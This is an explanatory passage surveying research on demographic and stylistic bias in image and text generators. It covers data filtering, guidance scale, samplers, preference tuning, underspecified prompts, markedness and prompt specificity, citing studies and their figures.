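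In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), OpenAI measured how filtering affected the training data for its image generator, DALL·E 2. To remove violent and sexual pictures, the company trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each kind, then improved them by having people label difficult cases. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed pictures didn't break any rule, because OpenAI had set the threshold to catch nearly all the unwanted ones.

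The team then trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the web may show women in sexualised pictures more often than men, and that the classifiers may have learned biases of their own. The company gave the same two explanations in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* the following year.

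Across the whole dataset, the filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have dropped from 50% to about 48% of the combined mentions. That change is too small to explain by itself why nearly all the women disappeared from the pictures of CEOs. Perhaps the filters removed a much larger proportion of female executives than of women in general, or perhaps GLIDE turned a small change in its data into a large one in its output. OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO pictures, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

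OpenAI's solution was to reweight the data. Its own illustration starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. If each dog picture counts twice during training, the balance is even again. Real pictures don't sort themselves so neatly, so the team trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full dataset or the filtered one, and calculated

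weight = P(full dataset | picture) ÷ P(filtered dataset | picture)

A picture that the classifier gives an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset gets a weight of 4. The team kept this classifier simple so that it would learn which broad categories the filter had thinned out rather than the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. A model retrained with the weights behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data on the examples the team had found.

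The repair aims to restore the proportions of the unfiltered data, which had already led GLIDE to generate more male than female CEOs. It also can't bring back the deleted pictures, so a group can regain its share of the training signal and still appear in fewer poses, places and jobs than before.

### The depth of the network

*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network's depth affects the skew in its output. The team trained small diffusion models on handwritten digits, 90% sixes and 10% nines, and varied the number of encoding blocks, which compress a picture into a more abstract summary. A model with two blocks produced nearly the same proportions as its data, but models with three to six blocks produced too few nines. The pattern was the same with 80/20, 70/30 and 60/40 splits. A two-block model with about as many parameters as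 the six-block one still roughly matched the proportions of its data, so the cause appears to be depth rather than size.

Hakemi and colleagues explain this by comparing a diffusion model to a memory. A shallow network keeps training examples fairly separate. A deeper one merges similar examples into groups and tends to produce the most common kind in each group. If it merges seven examples of the digit 6 with three of the digit 9, it will produce a 6 from that group nearly every time, instead of 70% of the time.

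On CelebA, the team reports an amplification of 12.82 percentage points, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues found an average shift of 0.71 for clear-cut attributes in a similar experiment. The two teams trained different networks, so the disagreement may be a sign that architecture matters. It also means that neither figure can safely be applied to a commercial generator. In the digit experiment, the deeper models produced pictures that were more visually varied but also more skewed, so a developer who checked only for variety would have missed the skew.

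### How guidance multiplies a small advantage

Guidance makes images match the prompt more closely, at the cost of variety. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt and another with a blank prompt. The sampler takes the difference between the two, multiplies it by the guidance scale w, and adds the result to the blank-prompt prediction. In the ideal case, this draws pictures from the distribution

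p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)^w

Here x is a picture and y is the prompt. p(x) is how likely the picture is without a prompt, and p(y | x) is how well the prompt fits the picture. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and the model produces its unguided output for the prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention, as do the figures below. Some papers use w = 0 for the unguided output, which makes all their values lower by one. The default scale is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs.

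Suppose two groups are equally common in pictures generated without a prompt, and a particular prompt fits the first group three times as well as the second. The odds in favour of the first group are then 3^w to 1.

| Guidance scale w | Odds for the better-fitting group | Its share of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
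| 7.5 | about 3,800 to 1 | over 99.9% |

At 7.5, the formula treats the prompt as if the user had supplied the same piece of evidence seven and a half times.

Guidance can favour the smaller group. It increases a group's share when the prompt makes that group more common than it is with a blank prompt, and reduces it when the prompt makes the group less common. Suppose 75% of the pictures from a blank prompt show women, and a certain prompt fits men twice as well as women. Without guidance (w = 1), the odds that a picture shows a man are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so 40% of the pictures show men. At w = 2, the odds are 1/3 × 2² = 4/3, so 57% show men.

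Real samplers depart from the formula for several reasons. The pictures within a group don't all fit the prompt equally well, so a group with a lower average fit can still contain some of the best-fitting pictures. Even when the formula holds at every noise level, the steps between levels may not lead exactly to the intended result, which is why Kim and colleagues distinguish the target distribution from the one the sampler produces. The network also only approximates the two predictions, and the sampler takes a limited number of steps. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

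### Dividing the bias between model and guidance

To find out how much guidance contributes, Kim and colleagues divide the total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at w − share at w_ref) + (share at w_ref − target share)

The first part is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. For an ordinary model, the reference scale w_ref is 1. If the target is 50% women, and a model produces 40% women without guidance and 25% with it, the total bias is −25 percentage points, with −10 from the model and −15 from guidance.

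The team tested three generators with the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an" followed by one of 33 occupations. They made 100 pictures per occupation at each of five scales, and repeated this with three sets of starting noise. On FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across the scales averaged 15.9 percentage points over the occupations. The shifts were bigger in a simpler test, where the team trained on CelebA and used a separate classifier to guide faces towards "smiling" or "blond hair". The share of women varied by 20.6 points for smiling faces and 39.2 points for blond ones.

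Guidance also affected mostly male and mostly female occupations differently. For 25 occupations with US workforce figures, the team compared low and high guidance scales using four wordings of the prompt. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of tests for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% for mostly female ones. The gap was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where the figures were 75.0% and 70.8%.

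The blank prompt helps explain the difference. According to the ideal formula, guidance leaves the share of women unchanged when the user's prompt and the blank prompt give the same share. In the experiments, the unchanged share was about 63% on FLUX.2 and 61% on Stable Diffusion 3, which suggests that a blank prompt gives mostly women on both models. An occupation that starts at 55% women is below both figures, so guidance makes its pictures more male even though women were the majority.

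The team then tested this with StayFair, a method that shifts the blank prompt's numerical representation towards "male" or "female" until the shares stay as stable as possible across scales. After a shift towards "male", the point of no change moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3, and the difference between male and female occupations shrank. In the main test on FLUX.2, StayFair cut the variation across scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points and the average distance from equal shares by 6.7 points. The trained network was the same throughout, so these results are strong evidence that guidance itself adds skew.

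Guidance explains less of the racial skew. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3 with four racial groups, StayFair lowered the average bias only from 48.3 to 45.1 points. The division into two parts also assumes that an unguided model follows its training data, which Kim and colleagues didn't check for these generators. What they call model bias could include errors from training as well as skew in the data.

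Guidance can also undo earlier corrections. The team took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had debiased at a guidance scale of 7.5 and ran them at other scales. The share of women varied by 13.2 percentage points for one debiasing method and 19.3 for another, so a fairness figure measured at one scale may not hold at others.

### Different samplers, the same model

Guidance is only one of the sampler's settings. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, in *How I Met Your Bias* (2026), kept the trained models fixed and varied the other settings too. In one of their datasets, 90% of the examples of each handwritten digit share a background colour. With low guidance and few denoising steps, fewer than 90% of the digits one model generated had their usual colour, so the sampler had reduced the bias. High guidance amplified the bias in the same model, pushing the figure above 90%.

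The number of steps affected the share of men even in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", Roos and colleagues show an example with 98% men at 50 steps. Between 6 and 250 steps, the male share ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. The share of women therefore varied nearly fourfold, from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. No setting they tried came near an even split. They didn't estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so the test shows only that the settings affect the share of men in the output.

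Roos and colleagues think that a sampler with few steps makes early numerical errors that push some pictures away from the usual result, and that later steps repair the picture's appearance without changing the attribute back. Adding fresh noise during generation increased the bias, although they had expected it to push pictures away from the usual result too, since it makes the path less predictable. They tentatively suggest that most paths lead to a typical picture, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than to leave one. In the digit experiments, the noise mattered only during a middle stretch of generation, presumably when the background colour was being settled.

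These results make it harder to say what proportions a model has "learned". Roos and colleagues suggest using the distribution that results from a very large number of steps, because it follows the model's equations most exactly. By that standard, a fast sampler with few steps can make a model look less skewed than it is. When an auditor reports the share of a generator's pictures that show men, that figure therefore depends on the generator's settings as well as the generator itself.

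### Temperature and the most likely word

In text models, temperature works much like guidance. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and then rescales the results, so a 60/40 split between "he" and "she" becomes 69/31.

A low temperature favours the most likely token, which may not belong to the largest group. Suppose a model is naming a character, and six women's names have a probability of 10% each while one man's name has 40%. At T = 1, 60% of the characters are women. At T = 0.5, each woman's name has a weight of 0.01 and the man's name has 0.16, so only 27% of the characters are women. A low temperature would therefore favour a group whose members share one very common name over a group with many different names.

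Low temperature can't be the main reason chatbots repeat themselves, though. GPT-4o gave Jang and colleagues the same answer 200 times at a temperature of 1.

### Why judges' taste for familiar text narrows a model

Preference tuning is usually blamed for making language models favour typical outputs. Developers first train a base model on web text. They then collect judgments, from people or other models, about which of its answers are better, and train it further to produce the kind of answer that judges rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this training narrows a model's output because judges like familiar text. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read.

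Their argument starts by splitting the reward for an answer into its real usefulness and a bonus for being typical:

reward(answer) = usefulness(answer) + α × log p_base(answer)

The base model's probability, p_base, measures how typical a text is, since the base model learned what ordinary text looks like. α measures how strongly the judges prefer familiar text, and it is zero if they have no such preference.

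Preference tuning usually maximises

average reward − β × D(p_new ‖ p_base)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets its strength. This problem has a known exact solution:

p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer) × exp(reward(answer) / β)

Putting the reward into this solution turns the typicality bonus into another power of p_base, because exp((α/β) × log p_base) is the same as p_base^(α/β). The result is

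p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)^γ × exp(usefulness(answer) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base model's distribution raised to the power γ. Whenever α is above zero, γ is above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. For equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it is built into the model.

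If α equals β, then γ = 2, and a 60/40 split between two equally good answers becomes 69/31. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the split becomes about 94/6. The exponents from training and sampling also multiply, so setting the temperature to 0.5 on a model with γ = 2 raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, which turns 60/40 into about 84/16.

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. On average, the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both with a margin of 0.07.

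This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing is probably also more predictable, so the estimate for α may partly reflect real differences in quality. The estimate also comes from average probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. The 94/6 figure above therefore illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict what a particular model will do.

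Preference tuning can narrow a model's output even when judges have no bias toward familiar text. Suppose two answers are equally likely in the base model, and 60% of judges prefer the first. Under the standard model of such choices, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the solution above gives the first answer odds of e^4.05, or nearly 58 to 1, so the tuned model returns it about 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of algorithmic cause, but argue that typicality bias would remain even if developers fixed it.

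Many developers now use models as judges, which could create a loop in which narrow models reward even narrower ones. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports some evidence against this. In its experiments, post-training (all training after the base model, including preference tuning) made a model's writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge. However, the paper also cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. If judges start with that preference, they could narrow other models' output even without a loop.

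### Which stage of training does it?

The clearest way to test the theory is to measure variety after each stage of training. Liu did this in a study summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, preserved the variety of the output, but direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning, reduced it. Afterwards, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, all the answers generated for a given question meant the same thing. This could be an improvement for factual questions, since many have a single right answer, but it is more clearly a loss for stories.

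Fine-tuning on narrow examples can also narrow a model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who investigated why language models write so many stories about lighthouses and characters called Elias. In one open model, they traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the data used after the initial training. This supports Hooker's view that later stages matter. It also partly supports people who look first to the dataset, because the cause was still data, though it was a small set chosen by developers and not the web.

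*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) contradicts the idea that tuned models always become too narrow. It compared the variety of a model's answers with that of the target data. The answers could be too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and supervised fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target in both cases. This result applies to learning from examples, and the paper accepts that preference tuning reduces variety. Loss of variety therefore should not be attributed to fine-tuning in general.

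If preference tuning only raises the base model's probabilities to a power, the tuned model should still be able to produce the rarer answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover them by asking models for several answers with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling. When asked directly to name a US state, a model kept returning California and Texas. Claude 4 Sonnet, asked for a distribution over the states, gave one close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety.

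Verbalized sampling may work because it asks for many answers at once, not because it asks for their probabilities. The model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions that have many valid ones. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers and the verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Under either explanation, the model can still produce the rarer answers after tuning.

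### "Time is a river"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran the best-known test of how narrow the output of tuned models has become. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for slogans or stories, and chose 100 for the main experiment. Each model answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The study covered more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail.

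To compare answers, the team converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the cosine similarity of every pair, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

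The team also tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. This method drops tokens whose probability is too low relative to that of the most likely token. Fewer pairs were nearly identical, but 61.2% still had a similarity above 0.8. In the study's most quoted example, the 25 models wrote metaphors about time. A map of the results had two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

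In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues questioned the comparison behind these numbers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format, so they will look much more alike than answers to unrelated requests, even if their ideas differ. The team therefore measured how similar answers to the same request were when their ideas differed, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label each answer.

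| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (language-model labels) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped embeddings) | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs, min-p sampling | 61.2% |

Against the stricter baseline, the effect is still two to three times the expected level, rather than more than a thousand times. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the answers to different requests as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

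The time metaphors were even more concentrated than two clusters would suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Of 2,150 answers that the original team shared, 90.2% made the same comparison, only 3.3% mentioned weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so these figures overstate how repetitive the models are in general.

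Neither team has a comparison with people. "Time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a crowd of human writers might use it very often too. If 80% of people would choose a river, the models have reproduced their data, but if only 20% would, the models have narrowed it considerably. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The study shows that tuned models repeat themselves, but without a human baseline or a comparison of the same models before and after tuning, it doesn't identify preference tuning as the cause. Jiang and colleagues also leave the cause open.

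Another part of their study bears on the mechanism. They had 25 people rate each of several answers to the same requests, then compared the ratings with those of reward models, the programs that score answers in place of human judges during preference tuning. The two agreed noticeably less when people considered the answers about equally good. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, because correlations shrink when ratings lie close together. But if a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers, training will still favour the one with the higher score and make the other rare.

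Rewording a request can make the answers less concentrated on one idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that could be classified. The number of different ideas didn't increase significantly, so the models mostly moved from their most common idea to others they already used.

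### From repeated metaphors to people

Most of this evidence concerns jokes, metaphors and US states, and there is little evidence that it applies to gender or race. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a way to test this, in which a model signs its answers equally often with names from different groups and artificial judges favour one group. Any imbalance after training must then come from the preference stage. The paper uses artificial bias because, it reports, no known public preference dataset both identifies its judges and has answers that carry such names. Whether real judges reward some groups' names over others is therefore largely untested.

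The characters that language models invent also don't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which tuning only sharpens the base model's distribution. In that case, an underspecified prompt about a CEO should produce an even larger share of men than the web does, but the American CEOs in the test by Zheng and colleagues were mostly women. That output is narrow, as the theory predicts, but it favours the opposite group. Sharpening can't turn a minority into a majority when there are only two equally useful answers, so either the base models already favoured women for such prompts, or the judges and developers rewarded something other than the typical case.

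## The view that a vague prompt has no neutral answer

Some people doubt that an image generator can answer a vague prompt such as "a mechanic" neutrally. A picture has to show a gender, an age and a place even if the prompt names none, so every default is a choice. People who blame the data or the training process, by contrast, usually assume that a better generator would answer without bias. The doubters think the useful remedy is for users who care who appears in the picture to say so in the prompt.

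### What descriptions leave out

Written descriptions and pictures leave out different information about a scene. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) examines what this means for image generators. A picture of "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet" needs a particular breakfast and a particular animal, and both vary from country to country. For "a man counting money in a car", the generator has to pick a currency and a side for the steering wheel. English also lets a writer mention "a boss addressing workers" without specifying the boss's gender.

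Writers omit many details because all their readers will fill them in the same way. Few captions mention that the people in a photograph are wearing clothes, and a generator that treated unmentioned clothing as absent would produce many images of nude people. Hutchinson and colleagues call such details unmarked defaults. A generator has to fill them in with whatever is typical, which can also lead it to depict a boss as a man when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

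"Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks" presents two ways to handle a vague prompt such as "a boss". Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture stays as vague as the text, so the boss might be a stick figure or stand with their back to the viewer. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of pictures that covers the possible readings, with many different people as the boss. The paper describes the set as more practical, but someone still has to decide which possibilities it should cover and how to measure its variety.

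The "no neutral answer" argument applies less well to a set of images than to a single one. One photograph can't be neutral about gender, but a hundred photographs can be close to a reference distribution or far from it. The argument explains why there must be a default, and its supporters point to the way people write captions to explain why that default is so often a particular kind of person.

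### "Person" and its exceptions

Linguists call a form marked when it carries an extra sign that its counterpart lacks. "Lioness" is marked by its ending, while "lion" is unmarked and can also refer to the whole species. The linguist Deborah Tannen writes that the unmarked form "carries the meaning that goes without saying". The idea was first applied to pairs of speech sounds, and later writers extended it to social categories.

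Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP, the caption-scoring model, had picked up this habit from its 400 million English captions. For each of 86,744 photographs from FairFace, they checked whether CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than every caption that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". They did the same with captions that named a gender or an age range.

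| People in the photographs | Competing captions | "A photo of a person" fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| White | Seven racial groups | 47.9% |
| Any other racial group | Seven racial groups | under 17% |
| Men | Two genders | 26.7% |
| Women | Two genders | 15.2% |
| Aged 30 to 39 | Nine age ranges | about 58% |
| Over 70 | Nine age ranges | 6.7% |

The caption "person" fitted white and male faces better than it fitted others, but the difference was one of degree, since CLIP still matched nearly three-quarters of the men to a gendered caption instead. The percentages for race, gender and age can't be compared with one another, because each test had a different number of alternatives to "person".

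*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested the same idea more simply, by comparing two captions. For white faces, CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a white person" in 51%, 54% and 33% of cases across three sets of photographs. For Black and Asian faces, it tended to score the caption that named the group higher. The pattern therefore also appears with other photographs, though its strength varies considerably.

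A companion study, *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), tested BLIP, a model that can caption pictures and answer questions about them, on photographs of people who had stated their own race. BLIP's captions never mentioned race for white people, but did so for up to 36% of Asian people and up to 18% of Black people. Asked "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 97% of white people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. A developer who used such a model to caption training pictures would train the next generator on captions that also leave out race for white people.

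Wolfe and Caliskan also used CLIP to steer an early image generator towards "an American person", starting from the same photographs. The generator lightened the skin of people from every group. In the images that started from photographs of Black people, a patch of forehead became 35% brighter on average.

A year later, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. They generated 50 pictures of "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 for each of 135 more specific prompts, then used CLIP embeddings to measure the cosine similarity between the sets. Pictures of "a person" scored 0.64 against pictures of men, 0.59 against women and 0.41 against people "of nonbinary gender". The same pictures scored 0.71 against people from Europe and 0.68 against people from North America, but only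 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia.

The gap between continents is large, but the gap between men and women is small. The scores measure resemblance, not the share of the 50 people who were men. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, found that an earlier version of Stable Diffusion showed women in 66% of its pictures of a "person", although at least 70% of the people looked white. These models are evidence that markedness can pass from captions into a model, but they are all several generations old, so they are a poor guide to who a current generator will show.

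*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) applies the same idea to text. It takes "white" and "man" as the unmarked groups and looks for words that set language models' descriptions of other groups apart. This starting assumption came from earlier studies, which had found both groups unmarked in web data.

### Twenty-five women in a hundred mechanics

Captions can make a model's default output more skewed than its training images. In LAION, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, Seshadri and colleagues found that 68% of captions for female mechanics include the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. People apparently tend to write "female mechanic" when the mechanic is a woman and "mechanic" when he is a man.

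Suppose that women are 25 of every 100 mechanics pictured. The two rates then divide the pictures as follows.

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Caption states gender | 17 | 22.5 | 43% |
| Caption doesn't state gender | 8 | 52.5 | 13% |

Among the captions that don't state gender (the bottom row), the share of women is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.525), or about 13%. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles these captions, so a model that faithfully reproduced their proportions would show a woman about 13% of the time. This is about half of women's share of the dataset, and it would happen without any training error or effect from guidance.

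The figure for real models is probably somewhat higher, because they don't keep the two kinds of caption strictly apart. A picture captioned "female mechanic" also teaches the model something about mechanics.

The arithmetic is awkward for anyone who hopes to fix the default by balancing the pictures. In general,

odds of a woman, gender unstated = odds of a woman overall × (1 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.30)

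The last factor is 0.46, so the odds that a pictured mechanic is a woman fall by more than half when the caption doesn't mention gender. If half of all pictured mechanics were women and captioning habits stayed the same, women would still appear in only 31% of the images captioned "mechanic" with no mention of gender. An even split among those images would require a dataset in which 69% of mechanics were women. Captioning habits might change, though, since people would have less reason to point out female mechanics if they became common.

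Across the 62 occupations in the study, the more women the pictures showed, the less often the captions used female words. The correlation is moderate (−0.46), and mechanics are a clear example. For engineers, women appear in 25% of the training pictures but in 10% of those whose captions don't mention gender. Any claim that a model exaggerates its data therefore depends on which captions the researcher compares with the prompt.

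The explanation partly supports the view that the data is to blame, since people wrote these captions and the model learned from them. But counting the people in the pictures would not reveal the problem.

### Cars for nobody in particular

Pictures without people have defaults too. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, used five models to generate 8,000 pictures of cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. Some prompts named only the object ("car, one product only, no people"), and others added one of nine groups, as in "car for women". Each model produced 20 pictures per prompt. GPT-4o labelled features such as colour and body type, and human reviewers agreed with 92.3% of the 1,040 labels they checked.

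The team measured how much each group's pictures differed from those for the plain prompt, using a score that is 0 when the two sets have the same mix of features and 1 when they have nothing in common. The plain prompt's pictures were closest to those for "middle-aged" (0.222) and "white" (0.234). They were furthest from those for "elderly" (0.302), "women" (0.295) and "Latinx" (0.291), with "men" in between at 0.266. The order varied by model, and two of the five produced default pictures closest to those for "men".

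These gaps are modest and the samples are small, but Choi and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 360 differences from the plain prompt were statistically significant at the 1% level.

The result can also be explained without claiming that models design cars for middle-aged white people. Hardly anyone writes "a laptop for middle-aged people", so a model may have learned few associations with the phrase and therefore produce a picture close to the default. This explanation fits the theory of markedness well, but it concerns which words change a picture and is little evidence of whose taste the default suits.

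Naming a group often changed the pictures drastically. In 852 of the combinations tested (26.6%), all 20 pictures had the same value for a feature. Some of that uniformity is unremarkable, because the features included whether there was writing in the background, but some is harder to excuse. Black Forest Labs' Flux made every laptop for women rose gold, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 made every teddy bear for Black people chocolate brown. Both Flux and Google's Imagen 4 produced menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women".

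### Does naming the person work?

Specifying gender in a prompt should correct the skew that a vague prompt produces, and early evidence mostly supports this. Naik and Nushi added a gender, race or age to occupations and generated 250 pictures per prompt. DALL·E 2 had shown almost no women as CEOs or programmers by default, but when the prompt specified a gender, it got it wrong in only about 5% of the difficult cases the paper lists, such as "male childcare worker" and "female security guard". The first version of Stable Diffusion was much less reliable.

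| Prompt to Stable Diffusion | Pictures showing the other gender |
|---|---|
| "a female cook" | 10% |
| "a female roofer" | 19% |
| "a female police officer" | 24% |
| "a male housekeeper" | 25% |
| "a male receptionist" | 53% |
| "a male administrative assistant" | 60% |

A classifier labelled these pictures, and its mistakes could account for some of DALL·E 2's 5%, but they can't plausibly explain why a prompt that asks for a man returns women 60% of the time. Prompts that specified race could fail too. At least 9% of DALL·E 2's pictures of a "black mail carrier" or "black crane operator" appeared to show white people.

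Even when a model showed the gender the prompt asked for, the pictures could be worse. Naik and Nushi compared generated pictures with photographs from Bing image search, using a standard score for how closely one set of pictures resembles another. The generated pictures usually resembled the photographs more closely when the prompt named the gender the model would have shown anyway. DALL·E 2 did better with male CEOs and roofers than with female ones, and better with female nurses than with male ones. A lack of variety also worsens the score and may be part of the cause. DALL·E 2's "female announcers", for instance, were mostly East Asian women who looked much alike.

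The problem persists in newer models. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts, based on stereotypes that people had written down for earlier tests of language models. One prompt in each set is neutral ("A person sprinting on a track field"), one adds the stereotype (a Black person) and one adds its opposite (a white person). Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, made three pictures for each prompt, and a second model judged what they showed.

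With the neutral prompts, 52% of the pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. The team had kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes that leaned towards the stereotype, so these figures aren't a general rate. The more useful comparison is between requests that agree with the default and requests that contradict it.

| Neutral pictures that showed the stereotype | Request for the stereotype succeeded | Request for its opposite succeeded |
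|---|---|---|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two | 81% | about 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |

The gap widens as the default gets stronger. Part of this is unrelated to stereotypes: some attributes are hard to draw or recognise, so both requests often fail in the top row, and scenes where the judge could see the stereotype every time must involve easily visible features. But the failures suggest that the default also has a real effect. In the scenes with the strongest default, 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite showed the stereotype instead, compared with 3% in scenes without a default. When prompted for "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture the team sampled.

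Naming the attribute still helped a lot. A scene that showed only the stereotype by default showed its opposite in more than half of pictures when the prompt asked for it. The pattern also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which the team hadn't used to choose the scenes. The team gave two commercial generators, GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, only the neutral prompts. Both leaned towards the stereotypes about as much as the open models did, but the test doesn't show how well they follow a request for the opposite.

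### Naming a country

A more specific prompt can still leave an important detail to the model's default, as when it names a continent but not a country. When Ghosh and Caliskan asked for "a person from Oceania", the pictures resembled those of Australians (similarity 0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74) far more than those of Papua New Guineans (0.31).

Generated pictures reflect people's surroundings better when the prompt names their country. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well pictures of ten ordinary things, such as a house, a road or a wedding, reflected their own surroundings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion generated the pictures, half from prompts that named the rater's country and half from prompts that named no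 country.

| Raters' country | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

When the prompt named no country, Americans scored the generated images 1.41 points higher than Greeks did for resemblance to their own surroundings. Naming the country cut the difference to 0.11 and raised scores in all 27 countries. The size of the gain also depended on the model, averaging 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion.

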